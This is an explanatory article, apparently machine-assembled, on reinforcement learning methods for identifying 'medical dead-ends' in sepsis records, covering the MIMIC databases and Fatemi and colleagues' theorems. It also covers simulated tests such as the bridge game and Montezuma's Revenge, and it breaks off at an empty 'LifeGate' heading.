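# Medical dead-ends: learning from hospital data which treatments to avoid

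## Sepsis records, reinforcement learning and the idea of a dead-end

A medical dead-end is a condition from which a patient will die whatever treatment comes next. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) applied it to intensive care in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They searched the hospital records of patients with sepsis for dead-ends and the treatments that lead to them. Sepsis suits this search because it is common and often fatal, and because clinicians decide on the same few treatments repeatedly during one illness.

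### Sepsis and its two treatments

In sepsis, the immune system reacts to an infection so strongly that the body damages its own tissues and organs. This can lead to shock, the failure of several organs and death, according to *Sepsis* (2024), a World Health Organization fact sheet. The fact sheet gives 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths worldwide, from data published in 2020. A newer analysis, *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021*, gives much higher figures for 2021, with 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths, nearly a third of all deaths that year.

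Most of the work on dead-ends uses the Sepsis-3 definition to decide which patients have sepsis. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* summarise it as a proven or suspected infection, together with a sudden rise of at least two points in the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score, which measures how badly the main organs are failing.

Sepsis lowers blood pressure, so the organs get too little blood. Antibiotics treat the infection, while two other treatments, the ones relevant here, support the circulation. Intravenous fluid, usually a salt solution, adds volume to the bloodstream. Vasopressors are drugs, chiefly norepinephrine, that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

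The current Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines (2026) suggest giving at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult. If blood pressure stays low, clinicians add vasopressors, with a first target of 65 mmHg for mean arterial pressure. The guideline panel rates the evidence for this volume of fluid as low certainty, and the evidence for giving fluid before vasopressors as very low certainty. It also asks clinicians to watch for harm from both too much and too little fluid. If blood flow to the organs is still poor after the initial fluid, the panel accepts either generous or sparing use of more, depending on the patient. Clinicians therefore have to decide every few hours how much fluid and how much vasopressor to give, and the guidelines leave much of that decision to them.

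### The MIMIC databases

Hospitals record what their clinicians decided and what happened afterwards. The best-known open collection of such records is MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, which holds data from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the third version, which covers 38,597 adults and 53,423 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012. It has an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per hospital admission. It includes vital signs checked by nurses, about one set an hour, as well as the drugs and fluids each patient received, staff notes, and dates of death, some of them from Social Security files. Any researcher who takes a course on protecting research participants and signs a data use agreement can apply for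 access.

*MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which runs from 2008 to 2022 and has 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people. Both versions come from routine care in one hospital. Nobody assigned treatments at random, and the data contain only the one course of treatment that clinicians chose for each patient.

Raw records of this kind are too irregular for most algorithms. Fatemi and colleagues therefore divided each stay into four-hour steps and averaged 44 variables within each step, including blood pressure, laboratory values, age and whether the patient was on a ventilator. They sorted the fluid and vasopressor doses in each step into five levels each, which makes 25 possible treatments.

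### Reinforcement learning on one patient

An invented patient illustrates the basic terms. The table gives two of her measurements for each four-hour step: mean arterial pressure, and lactate, which builds up when tissues run short of oxygen.

| Hour | Pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Treatment in the next four hours | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 4.1 | 1 litre of fluid, no vasopressor | 0 |
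| 4 | 59 | 3.9 | 1 litre of fluid, low-dose vasopressor | 0 |
| 8 | 66 | 2.8 | no fluid, low-dose vasopressor | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | 0 |
| 56 | 74 | 1.2 | neither; she leaves intensive care alive | +1 |

Each row describes a *state*, a summary of the patient's condition at one time. The theory assumes that the state and the next treatment together fix the chances of everything that can happen next, so the state must include whatever matters in the patient's history as well as the latest readings. Fatemi and colleagues try to achieve this with a neural network that condenses all measurements and treatments so far into 64 numbers. They cannot fully succeed, because two patients with the same 64 numbers may differ in something that no instrument measured. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) calls the state in treatment problems "an imperfect record of patient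 condition".

The *treatment* (most of the literature says "action") is one of the 25 combinations. It brings her to a new state, a move called a *transition*. The same treatment in the same state doesn't always have the same result, so the theory uses probabilities. $T(s,a,s')$ is the chance that a patient in state $s$ who gets treatment $a$ will be in state $s'$ one step later. A review for clinicians, *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, compares this to a prognosis.

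A *reward* is a number the researcher assigns to each transition. In the table, leaving intensive care alive has a reward of +1, and every other transition, including death, has a reward of 0. The AI Clinician, a sepsis system from 2018, instead based its reward on whether patients were alive after 90 days, according to *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026).

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each treatment. We can also describe the habits of a hospital's clinicians as a policy. For example, they give fluid alone to six in ten patients who are in her state at hour 0.

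The *value* of a treatment $a$ in a state $s$, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected total reward after giving it. With the reward in the table, the total over a stay is 1 for a patient who recovers and 0 for a patient who dies, so the value is the chance of recovery. The value also depends on later treatments, so we have to specify which policy the clinicians will follow afterwards. Often that is the best possible policy, and the value is then written $Q^*(s,a)$.

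Suppose that a litre of fluid at hour 0 takes her to a better state with probability 0.7 and to a worse one with probability 0.3. In the better state the best treatment gives a chance of recovery of 0.9, in the worse state only 0.4. The value of the litre of fluid is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The general form of this sum is the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[\,r + \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

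Here $r$ is the reward for the transition, and the maximum picks out the best treatment $a'$ in the next state. Many applications also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which this example leaves out. The equation carries the outcome at hour 56 back through the stay, one step at a time, until a decision at hour 0 has a value.

### Learning from a fixed set of records

Nobody knows the transition probabilities for real patients. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, doesn't need them. It starts from arbitrary values and corrects them one transition at a time, moving $Q(s,a)$ a little toward the reward plus the highest value available in the next state. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network takes the state as input and outputs one value for each treatment.

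When a program learning a computer game sets the value of a move too high, the error does little lasting damage, because the program makes the move, loses, and lowers the value. Programs can't learn by trial and error on patients, so reinforcement learning in healthcare is nearly always *offline*, meaning that it uses a fixed set of past records, with no new trials. *DeepEN* (2025), which presents a system for planning tube feeding in intensive care, calls such experiments on real patients "infeasible and unethical".

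The drawback is that errors in the estimates go uncorrected. In the invented patient's worse state, the best treatment gives a true chance of recovery of 0.4, and we assume clinicians have used it often enough for its estimate to be accurate. Ten other combinations have a true chance of only 0.3, and the records have just two patients for each. The chance that both patients on a given combination recovered is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, but the chance that this happened for at least one of the ten is about 61 per cent. When it does, the estimate for that combination is 1, and the maximum in the Bellman equation selects it. The litre of fluid at hour 0 then appears to be worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93 instead of 0.75, although nobody has learned anything new about the fluid.

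Bad luck does not cancel this out. For any one of the ten combinations, both patients will have died about half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, but the maximum ignores low estimates. The values therefore come out too high overall, especially for treatments that are rare in the records. This is called *overestimation*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same two steps, in which the maximum selects the optimistic error and the updates then spread it backward to earlier states.

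A neural network adds a further difficulty because it estimates a value for all 25 treatments in every state, including those that no clinician has ever tried there. It extrapolates the values of untried treatments from other cases. If one of these estimates is far too high, the learned policy will choose that treatment, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in their tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In sepsis, this problem affects the sickest patients. *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (2022) gives the example of patients with high SOFA scores, for whom the records have few or no cases of many treatments.

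Double Q-learning, which Fatemi and colleagues used, reduces overestimation by having one copy of the network select the treatment and another estimate its value, so an overestimate in one copy may not recur in the other. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) reports only a slight benefit from this method when the data are fixed. This is expected, because neither copy has any outcome to learn from where nobody tried the treatment. Newer methods lower the estimated values of rare treatments or keep the learned policy close to what clinicians did. With any of these methods, the direction of the error matters because a value that is too high can make a hopeless state look survivable.

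### Terminal states, dead-ends and rescue states

Fatemi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of state. One is the *terminal state*, the last recorded state of a patient's stay. It is classed as either recovery, meaning discharge from intensive care, or death. The last entry for a patient who died may come hours or days before the death.

A *dead-end* is a state from which death follows with probability one, whatever treatments the patient gets. A *rescue state* is a state from which the patient recovers with probability one if clinicians choose the right treatments.

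These definitions are strict. The invented patient is in neither kind of state at hour 0, when her best chance is 0.75, and her worse state, at 0.4, is not a dead-end either. Even a state with a best chance of one in a hundred would not count as a dead-end. Most real patients are presumably somewhere in between, so a practical method needs thresholds as well as definitions. "Whatever treatments" also covers only the treatments in the model, which in the sepsis studies are the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Ventilation is one of the 44 variables that describe the patient, and surgery to remove the source of an infection is not among the treatments. A dead-end in this sense is a state that no choice of fluid and vasopressor can turn around, given the rest of the care that such patients received.

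The definitions of a dead-end and a rescue state differ in how many treatments must meet a condition. Let $F_D(s,a)$ be the probability that treatment $a$ in state $s$ leads at once to death, and $P_D(s,a)$ the probability that it leads to a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues prove that $s$ is a dead-end exactly when $P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) = 1$ for *all* treatments. If $F_R$ and $P_R$ are the corresponding probabilities for immediate recovery and for reaching a rescue state, then $s$ is a rescue state exactly when $P_R(s,a) + F_R(s,a) = 1$ for *at least one* treatment.

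A patient in a dead-end stays in dead-ends until death, whatever treatment clinicians choose. A patient in a rescue state is not yet safe, because clinicians must choose the right treatment at each step, and a wrong one can move the patient out of the rescue states, possibly into a dead-end.

Nothing marks the moment when a patient enters a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues note on the poster for their paper that terminal states are signalled on entry, while dead-ends and rescue states are not and may occur long before the end. Suppose another patient's organs pass the point of repair at hour 20 and he dies at hour 60. In between, his blood pressure may stay on target because a vasopressor is holding it there. Clinicians choose his treatment ten more times, but none of these choices affects the outcome. The only unmistakable event in his chart is the death at hour 60. The decisions that could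 still have mattered all came before hour 20, so a warning would have to come in time for the last of them.

A patient's chart cannot show that the patient had reached a dead-end. It shows that the patient died after the treatments given, but in a dead-end the patient would have died after every other treatment too. A single recovery from a state proves that it is not a dead-end, but no number of deaths proves that it is one if some treatments were never tried there. Offline estimates are least reliable for those untried treatments. Neither outcome is enough to identify a rescue state, because a death may be the result of a wrong choice and a recovery may have been luck.

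The AI Clinician and other early sepsis systems used reinforcement learning to find the best treatment for each patient state. In 2021 Fatemi and colleagues introduced Dead-end Discovery (DeD), which instead uses the same kind of records to find dead-ends and the treatments likely to lead to them, so that clinicians can avoid those treatments.

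## What the proofs guarantee

Dead-end Discovery depends on rewards that turn the value of a treatment into a probability of death. Fatemi and colleagues proved several results about these values. The main one, Theorem 1, concerns the true values, which nobody knows for real patients. Proposition 1 covers estimated values, but only under conditions that are hard to meet with hospital records.

### Two copies of the decision problem

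The construction starts with two copies of the sepsis decision problem that differ only in their rewards. Both have the same states, 25 treatments and transition probabilities. In the death copy, the reward is −1 for a transition to death and 0 for every other transition, including recovery. The recovery copy uses the reward from the invented patient's table, +1 for recovery and 0 for everything else.

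Assuming the best possible later care, the values in the two copies are $Q_D^*(s,a)$, between −1 and 0, and $Q_R^*(s,a)$, between 0 and 1.

Neither copy has a discount factor, because discounting would make a slow death look like a moderate risk. The patient who enters a dead-end at hour 20 and dies at hour 60, ten treatments later, has a value of −1 at hour 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, his value would be −0.9⁹, or about −0.39. A patient with a 39 per cent chance of dying in the next four hours, and otherwise sure to recover, would have the same value.

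In the death copy, the total reward over a stay is −1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so the expected total is minus the probability of death. $Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the expected total after giving treatment $a$ in state $s$, with the best possible care from then on, so $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment.

An ordinary mortality score estimates the risk of death under usual care, not the best care. Suppose half the patients in some state die under usual care, but only a tenth would die under the best care. A well-calibrated mortality score is then 0.5, while $-Q_D^*$ for the best treatment is 0.1. A state can therefore have a very high mortality score without being a dead-end, if the care in the records was poor.

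### Splitting the risk into three parts

Fatemi and colleagues break $Q_D^*$ down according to where the patient goes next. The Bellman equation adds up the contributions of all possible next states, and there are four kinds:

- A dead-end. The reward on entry is 0 and the value from there on is −1, so these states contribute minus the probability of entering one, $-P_D(s,a)$.
- Death. The reward is −1 and nothing follows, so the contribution is minus the probability of immediate death, $-F_D(s,a)$.
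- Recovery. The contribution is 0.
- Any other state. The reward is 0, but some patients in these states will die later even with the best care. The probability of getting to such a state and then dying anyway is $M_D(s,a)$, and the contribution is $-M_D(s,a)$.

The sum is

$$-Q_D^* = P_D + F_D + M_D,$$

with every term taken for the same treatment $a$ in the same state $s$.

The step for dead-ends needs the lemma that a state is a dead-end exactly when all its treatments have the value −1. One direction is easy, because every stay that passes through a dead-end ends in death and has a total reward of −1, so the average is also −1.

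For the other direction, no stay can have a total below −1, so an average of these totals can equal −1 only if every possible stay has a total of −1. So if all treatments in a state have the value −1, every possible next state is either death or another state whose treatments all have the value −1. The same argument applies there, and so on until the patient dies.

For example, a treatment might lead to a dead-end with probability 0.3, to immediate death with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a state in which a quarter of patients die despite the best care.

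| Next state | Probability | Chance of death from there, with best care | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-end | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Death | 0.1 | (already dead) | 0.10 |
| Other state | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.55 |

So $-Q_D^*$ is 0.55. After this treatment, at least 55 per cent of patients will die, however good their later care is.

### The security cap

Treatment security is the condition that a policy should use a treatment less often the more likely it is to end in a dead-end or immediate death. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, first proposed it for programs that explore by trial and error. The 2021 version reads

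$$P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \ge \lambda \;\Longrightarrow\; \pi(s,a) \le 1-\lambda.$$

If a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with probability 0.8, the policy may choose it at most 20 per cent of the time. The condition is strictest when $\lambda = P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a)$, so it amounts to $\pi(s,a) \le 1 - P_D(s,a) - F_D(s,a)$.

Nobody can apply this directly, because it requires a list of all the dead-ends and the probability of reaching each of them. Fatemi and colleagues replace it with a cap that depends only on a value:

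$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a).$$

By the decomposition, $1 + Q_D^*$ equals $1 - P_D - F_D - M_D$. Since $M_D$ can't be negative, this is at most $1 - P_D - F_D$, which is at most $1-\lambda$ whenever $P_D + F_D$ is at least $\lambda$. Any policy that stays under the cap therefore satisfies treatment security for every $\lambda$, without anyone needing to know $\lambda$, $P_D$ or $F_D$.

Fatemi and colleagues call $1 + Q_D^*$ the "maximum hope of a positive outcome". For the treatment in the table, this value is 0.45, so a policy may choose the treatment at most 45 per cent of the time. Security alone would allow 60 per cent. The difference of 0.15 is $M_D$, the risk of a later death that good care can't prevent.

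The difference can be much larger. Suppose a treatment never leads straight to death or a dead-end, but always leads to a state where nine in ten patients die despite the best care. Treatment security places no limit on the treatment, because that state isn't a dead-end, while the cap limits the probability of choosing it to 10 per cent. The cap is arguably more sensible here, since that state is not much better than a dead-end.

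### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 has six parts. T1, T3 and T5 concern the death copy, and T2, T4 and T6 are their counterparts in the recovery copy.

- **T1.** A treatment is certain to lead to a dead-end or immediate death exactly when $Q_D^*(s,a) = -1$.
- **T2.** A treatment is certain to lead to a rescue state or immediate recovery exactly when $Q_R^*(s,a) = 1$.
- **T3.** There is a threshold $\delta_D$ between −1 and 0, the same for all states and treatments, such that $Q_D^*$ falls below it only for the treatments in T1.
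- **T4.** There is a threshold $\delta_R$ between 0 and 1, again the same everywhere, such that $Q_R^*$ rises above it only for the treatments in T2.
- **T5.** A policy that obeys the cap $\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$ satisfies treatment security.
- **T6.** If a treatment leads to a rescue state or immediate recovery with probability $\lambda$ or more, and the policy chooses it with probability at least $Q_R^*(s,a)$, then the policy chooses it with probability at least $\lambda$.

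A clinician treating one patient needs T3 more than T5. A cap of 0.45 limits how often a policy picks a treatment across many patients in the same state, so it does not settle whether this patient should get the treatment. A yes-or-no warning requires a threshold on the value scale, and T3 guarantees that a suitable threshold exists.

### Where the threshold lies

The proof of T3 uses the treatments that leave some chance of survival. If there are finitely many states and treatments, one of these has the highest risk of death, and any threshold between its value and −1 works. The threshold does not depend on how long patients spend in a dead-end before they die, which is another benefit of leaving out the discount factor.

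The published proof has a small error here. It takes the maximum risk over all treatments in states that are not dead-ends, but such a state can include a treatment that is certain to kill, which makes the maximum 1. The proof works if we exclude those treatments, as the statement of T3 does.

A more serious difficulty is that the proof does not give the threshold's value. If the worst treatment that still leaves hope saves one patient in a thousand, $\delta_D$ must be −0.999 or lower, and estimates would have to be accurate to the third decimal place to use it. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap above −1 could be tiny in principle.

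With infinitely many states, there may be no threshold that separates dead-ends from other states. For example, the best chance of survival could be one in ten in one state, one in a hundred in the next, one in a thousand in the next, and so on without end. None of these states is a dead-end, but their values get arbitrarily close to −1, the value of a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues prove their results for discrete states and remark that sums can become integrals in the continuous case. T3 needs an extra assumption in that case, that the best chance of survival stays above some fixed positive number in every state that is not a dead-end. This matters in practice because the sepsis states are lists of 64 real numbers.

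T4 puts its threshold at the other end of the scale, between treatments that make recovery certain and all the rest. Fatemi and colleagues use this threshold to confirm a suspected dead-end, by checking that $Q_R^*$ is also below $\delta_R$. Every dead-end passes this check, but so does the invented patient at hour 0, whose best chance of recovery is 0.75, because her recovery isn't certain either. A value above $\delta_R$ would rule out a dead-end, but a value below it is very little evidence of one unless researchers set the threshold much lower than T4 requires.

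In practice, the thresholds have to come from data. Fatemi and colleagues chose the ones they used on patients, −0.25 and 0.75 for the stricter warning, by comparing survivors with non-survivors. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which presents the later version of the method, instead compares the two versions over all possible settings of both thresholds.

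### Caps that no policy can obey

T5 concerns any policy that obeys the cap, but in some states no such policy exists. A policy can obey all the caps in a state only if the hopes of the available treatments add up to at least 1. Suppose a state has only two treatments, with hopes of 0.3 and 0.4. The policy may choose the first at most 30 per cent of the time and the second at most 40 per cent. Together these cover only 70 per cent of cases, and the clinician still has to do something in the other 30 per cent.

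Treatment security may also be impossible to satisfy, depending on what makes up the risks of 0.7 and 0.6. If they consist entirely of dead-ends and immediate deaths, security sets the same limits as the caps, and no policy can satisfy it. If later deaths contribute 0.3 to each risk, security allows up to 60 and 70 per cent, and many policies satisfy it.

In a dead-end every cap is 0, so any choice of treatment breaks a cap, but this is harmless because the choice makes no difference. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a Microsoft patent application based on the earlier theory, chooses at random among all the treatments in a dead-end. In other states, it divides each treatment's hope by the sum of all the hopes to get probabilities that add up to 1. In the state with two treatments, these probabilities are about 0.43 and 0.57, both above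 their caps. The inventors state that the resulting policy is always secure, but the cap guarantees this only where the hopes add up to at least 1.

With 25 treatments the caps rarely conflict, since they need to average only 0.04. But having many treatments also makes the caps weak. Suppose 24 treatments each lead to a dead-end with probability 0.96 and otherwise to a rescue state, while the remaining one always leads to a rescue state. The 24 dangerous treatments each have a cap of 0.04. A policy that picks among all 25 at random chooses each with probability 0.04, so it obeys every cap. Yet it sends 92 per cent of patients into a dead-end, even though a safe treatment was available.

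Dividing by the sum does better because it gives the safe treatment a probability of 0.51, but 47 per cent of patients still end up in a dead-end.

Theorem 1 caps how often a policy may choose each treatment, but it doesn't limit the total risk. The total also depends on how finely researchers divide the doses. If a dose combination has a hope of 0.1, its cap is 0.1. If researchers split it into two narrower combinations with the same hope, each gets a cap of 0.1, so the policy may choose the same range of doses twice as often. The caps are useful for marking particular treatments as dangerous, but a "secure" policy, meaning one that obeys them, isn't necessarily safe.

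T6 has the opposite problem. It sets a minimum on how often a policy chooses a good treatment, so if two treatments both make recovery certain, the policy would have to choose each of them 100 per cent of the time, which is impossible. Fatemi and colleagues use T6 only to confirm whether a treatment should be avoided, not to build a policy.

### What the second network adds

DeD estimates $Q_D^*$ and $Q_R^*$ with separate neural networks, the D-network and the R-network. But if every stay ends in either death or recovery, the two values carry the same information.

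For any policy, the probability of recovery is then 1 minus the probability of death. The policy with the lowest chance of death is also the one with the highest chance of recovery, so

$$Q_R^*(s,a) = 1 + Q_D^*(s,a).$$

The treatment in the table shows this. Its patients recover only through the other state, with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which equals 1 − 0.55. T5 and T6 together would then require a policy to choose each treatment with probability equal to its hope, which is possible only if the hopes add up to 1.

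The equation fails if a stay can go on forever. If clinicians could keep a patient in intensive care indefinitely, he would never die in the death copy and never recover in the recovery copy, so $Q_D^*$ and $Q_R^*$ could both be 0. Then $1 + Q_D^*$ is the best chance of avoiding death, not the best chance of recovery. The theory allows this because it requires only that some path from each state leads to an end. In hospital records every stay ends, so the equation holds.

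Fatemi and colleagues note that the check on $Q_R^*$ is redundant if $Q_D^*$ and the threshold $\delta_D$ are known. They include the R-network because these are not known. An accidental error in one separately trained network may not recur in the other, so a warning that requires both networks to agree is less likely to be a false alarm. Because $Q_R^* = 1 + Q_D^*$, the networks can also be tested without new data. Wherever the R-network's estimate differs from 1 plus the D-network's estimate, at least one of them is wrong.

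The two networks can agree and both be wrong, because they learn from the same patients. If the few patients who got a rare treatment all happened to recover, both networks will tend to rate it too highly. The D-network's estimate rises toward 0 and the R-network's toward 1, so the two still agree. Fatemi and colleagues expect both networks to overestimate in this way, which would lead to fewer false alarms and more missed dangers. Comparing the networks can't reveal errors they share, and requiring a warning from both makes missed dangers even more frequent.

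### Proposition 1: the guarantee with imperfect values

Theorem 1 is about $Q_D^*$, while a computer has only an estimate, $Q_D$. Proposition 1 states that the cap $\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$ still ensures treatment security if the estimate meets three conditions:

1. *Exact dead-ends.* In every dead-end, $Q_D$ is −1 for all treatments.
2. *Monotonicity.* In all other states, $Q_D(s,a)$ is no higher than the value one gets by putting the estimates for the next states into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.
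3. *No positive values.* $Q_D$ is never above 0.

As in the previous proof, monotonicity implies that $Q_D(s,a)$ is at most the recomputed value. Because the values of dead-ends are exact, the recomputed value includes all of $-P_D$ and $-F_D$. The other next states can't raise this total, because no estimate is positive. So $Q_D(s,a)$ is at most $-P_D - F_D$, however inaccurate the estimates for those other states are.

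In the example, suppose the computer wrongly treats the other state as safe, with a value of 0 instead of −0.25. The treatment's recomputed value is then −0.4 and the cap is 0.6, exactly the limit that security sets. An error of this kind removes the margin, but the guarantee still holds.

The ban on positive values is easy to enforce because a program can limit every estimate to between −1 and 0, but the other two conditions are much harder to meet.

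Fatemi and colleagues state that an overestimate for any state and treatment is enough to violate the monotonicity condition. The recomputation never lowers an estimate that satisfies the condition, and if every stay ends, repeating it leads to the true values. An estimate that satisfies the condition everywhere is therefore never higher than the true value.

Security can hold even when the condition fails. The true value in the example is −0.55. If the estimate is −0.50, the cap is 0.50, still under the 0.60 that security allows. If the estimate is −0.30, the cap is 0.70 and the policy may choose the treatment too often. The margin for overestimation is again $M_D$, which is 0.15 here. A treatment whose patients either enter a dead-end or recover has no margin, so any overestimate makes its cap too loose.

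Overestimation can also make dead-ends look survivable, which violates the requirement that their values be exact. For example, clinicians may have tried 24 of the 25 treatments in a dead-end, and every patient died. If the computer keeps its estimates in a table that starts at 0, the estimate for the untried treatment stays at 0. The Bellman equation uses the highest estimate, which is that 0, so the deaths don't lower the estimates for the treatments that led to the dead-end.

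Fatemi and colleagues show that if the values in dead-ends reach only $-(1-\epsilon)$ instead of −1, the guarantee weakens from $\pi(s,a) \le 1-\lambda$ to $\pi(s,a) \le 1-(1-\epsilon)\lambda$. For example, if dead-ends have a value of −0.5, a policy may give a probability of up to 0.5 to a treatment that is certain to lead to one.

Starting the table at −1 solves both problems, since an untried treatment then keeps the worst possible value. But every untried treatment also looks certain to kill, and Fatemi and colleagues point out that this may increase false positives. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri start at 0 instead and call it a "presumption of innocence". That suits a program that learns by trial and error, but with a fixed set of records an untried treatment's value stays at 0.

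A neural network extrapolates from other cases instead of keeping a separate entry for each treatment in each state, so neither starting point is strictly available. Fatemi and colleagues concede that monotonicity may not hold in general for such networks. Their sepsis study used them, so Proposition 1 doesn't cover its estimates, although it explains which errors would be harmful.

The true values of any policy, good or bad, always meet the three conditions, because a dead-end has the value −1 under every policy and the best next treatment is never worse than the one the policy would choose. Researchers could therefore estimate the value of what clinicians actually do, without taking a maximum over treatments that nobody tried. The resulting cap is stricter. If 40 per cent of patients in the example's other state die under usual care, instead of 25 per cent, the risk rises to 0.3 + 0.1 +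 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the cap falls from 0.45 to 0.36. The caps would then penalise some treatments for the poor care that usually follows them, but this seems a better error than the opposite one.

### Is avoidance an "exponentially smaller problem"?

Fatemi and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that finding $Q_D$ or $Q_R$ is "an exponentially smaller problem" than finding the best treatments. The argument is in their appendix, with conditions the main text leaves out.

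By Proposition 1, only the values that involve dead-ends have to be exact. These do not depend on the values of other states, because a patient in a dead-end can only move to another dead-end or to death. A computer can therefore ignore what might happen after any other treatment, which matters because ten steps with 25 treatments each allow 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, different sequences. The appendix claims this saving in computation "at least in the tabular case with -1 value-initialization", where each treatment in each state has its own table entry, starting at −1.

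Even under those conditions, the comparison is questionable, because Q-learning doesn't go through every sequence to find the best treatments. It uses the Bellman equation to learn one value for each treatment in each state. With a thousand states and 25 treatments, that makes 25,000 values, whether the aim is to avoid treatments or to recommend them. The number of sequences matters only if the number of states grows with the length of the patient's history, which may happen when the state has to include everything relevant from the past.

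The claim also doesn't hold for the full $Q_D^*$, because finding it is the same problem as finding the best treatment, with survival as the goal. A computer that knew $Q_D^*$ exactly for all 25 treatments could rank them by the best chance of survival each allows and choose the top one. The smaller task is to get the dead-ends right and let the other values err on the pessimistic side.

However, a table with −1 in every entry meets all three conditions of Proposition 1 without any learning, because dead-ends have the right value, no estimate is too high, and none is positive. All the caps are then 0, so every treatment in every state counts as certain to kill, and no policy can satisfy the caps. Proposition 1 protects against missed dangers but places no limit on false alarms. Any advantage of avoidance over recommendation has to come from estimates that also raise few false alarms, and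 there is no proof that the estimates do so.

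## Simulated worlds where the dead-ends are known

In a simulated world, the researcher sets the transition probabilities, so they can work out which states are dead-ends and check whether each warning is correct, which is impossible with hospital records. The theory behind DeD also comes from simulation, where Fatemi and colleagues first studied dead-ends as an obstacle to exploration.

### Exploration and the bridge effect

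A program that learns by trial and error, usually called an *agent*, starts with more or less random moves and finds out which earn a reward. This takes a very long time if most random moves lead to a dead-end and the reward is far away. Fatemi and colleagues (2019) call this combination the *bridge effect*. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri define it for an agent that chooses each move with equal probability. The effect exists if this agent is always less likely to get a reward in a given number of steps than to enter a dead-end.

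Their patent application tests the idea on a "bridge game", in which the agent has to cross a bridge from one end to the other. Any step off the bridge begins a fall of random length, and the run ends when the fall ends. In a simplified version, each position offers one move forward and one move off the side, so an agent that picks at random completes a 10-step crossing once in 1,024 tries on average, and a 24-step crossing once in about 17 million.

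The inventors tried three standard exploration methods on bridges of length 11, 13 and 15. One makes a random move a tenth of the time and otherwise the move with the highest estimated value. Another chooses moves more often the higher their estimated value, and the last one favours moves that the agent has rarely tried. All of them could need millions of runs. (The application states that length 13 took longer than length 15, which is probably a slip, since longer bridges should be harder.)

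The secure random walk instead chooses each move with a probability equal to that move's hope divided by the sum of all the hopes. A move's hope is 1 plus its value in a separate table, where a fall counts −1 and everything else 0. At first every entry is 0, so the agent steps off the bridge as often as it steps forward. With each fall, the −1 spreads further back toward the step that caused it. Once stepping off has a value of −0.9, its hope is 0.1, against 1 for moving forward, and the walk chooses it with probability 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. If this is true at every position, the agent completes the 24-step crossing about once in ten tries.

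The agent can learn all this from falls alone, before it ever finds the reward. It also learns about the positions one by one, so the effort should grow roughly in proportion to the length of the bridge. With purely random moves in the simplified version, the effort doubles with every extra step. On a bridge of length 25, the agent learned to cross in fewer than 3,000 runs.

In another test, on the bridge of length 11, the inventors mixed the secure random walk with moves that looked best for earning the reward. Learning was fastest without any such moves. This is plausible, because the agent has no useful estimates of where the reward is until it has reached the other end.

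The bridge game is an easy case for the method, since each step off the bridge is certain to end in a fall and there is always a safe alternative. The agent also has to fall many times to learn which steps are dangerous, and no one could allow that kind of learning with patients.

### *Montezuma's Revenge*

The 2019 paper also compares the secure random walk with standard methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player hunts for treasure in rooms full of traps. To get the first reward, a golden key, the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then onto a platform, climb down again, jump to avoid an enemy and climb another ladder. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a deep Q-network, a well-known program that here explored with occasional random moves, still scored 0 after 200 million frames. According to *Exploration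 by Random Network Distillation* (2018), purely random play finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the first room once every few million.

Scores in this game can show whether secure exploration helps an agent learn, but not whether the states the agent avoided were dead-ends, because there is no list of the game's dead-ends to compare them with.

It isn't clear which endings the agent should avoid. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri include the loss of a life among their examples of undesired endings. But *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a program, Go-Explore, that beat the human world record of 1.2 million points. One version of it sacrificed lives to get past hazards more quickly, since the game has no penalty for losing one. An agent trained to avoid losing lives would have avoided those moves. The same version often reached the treasure room at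 the end of a level with no lives left. A bug in the game stops players on their last life from going on to the next level, so for the purpose of finishing the game this was an unintended dead-end.

### LifeGate

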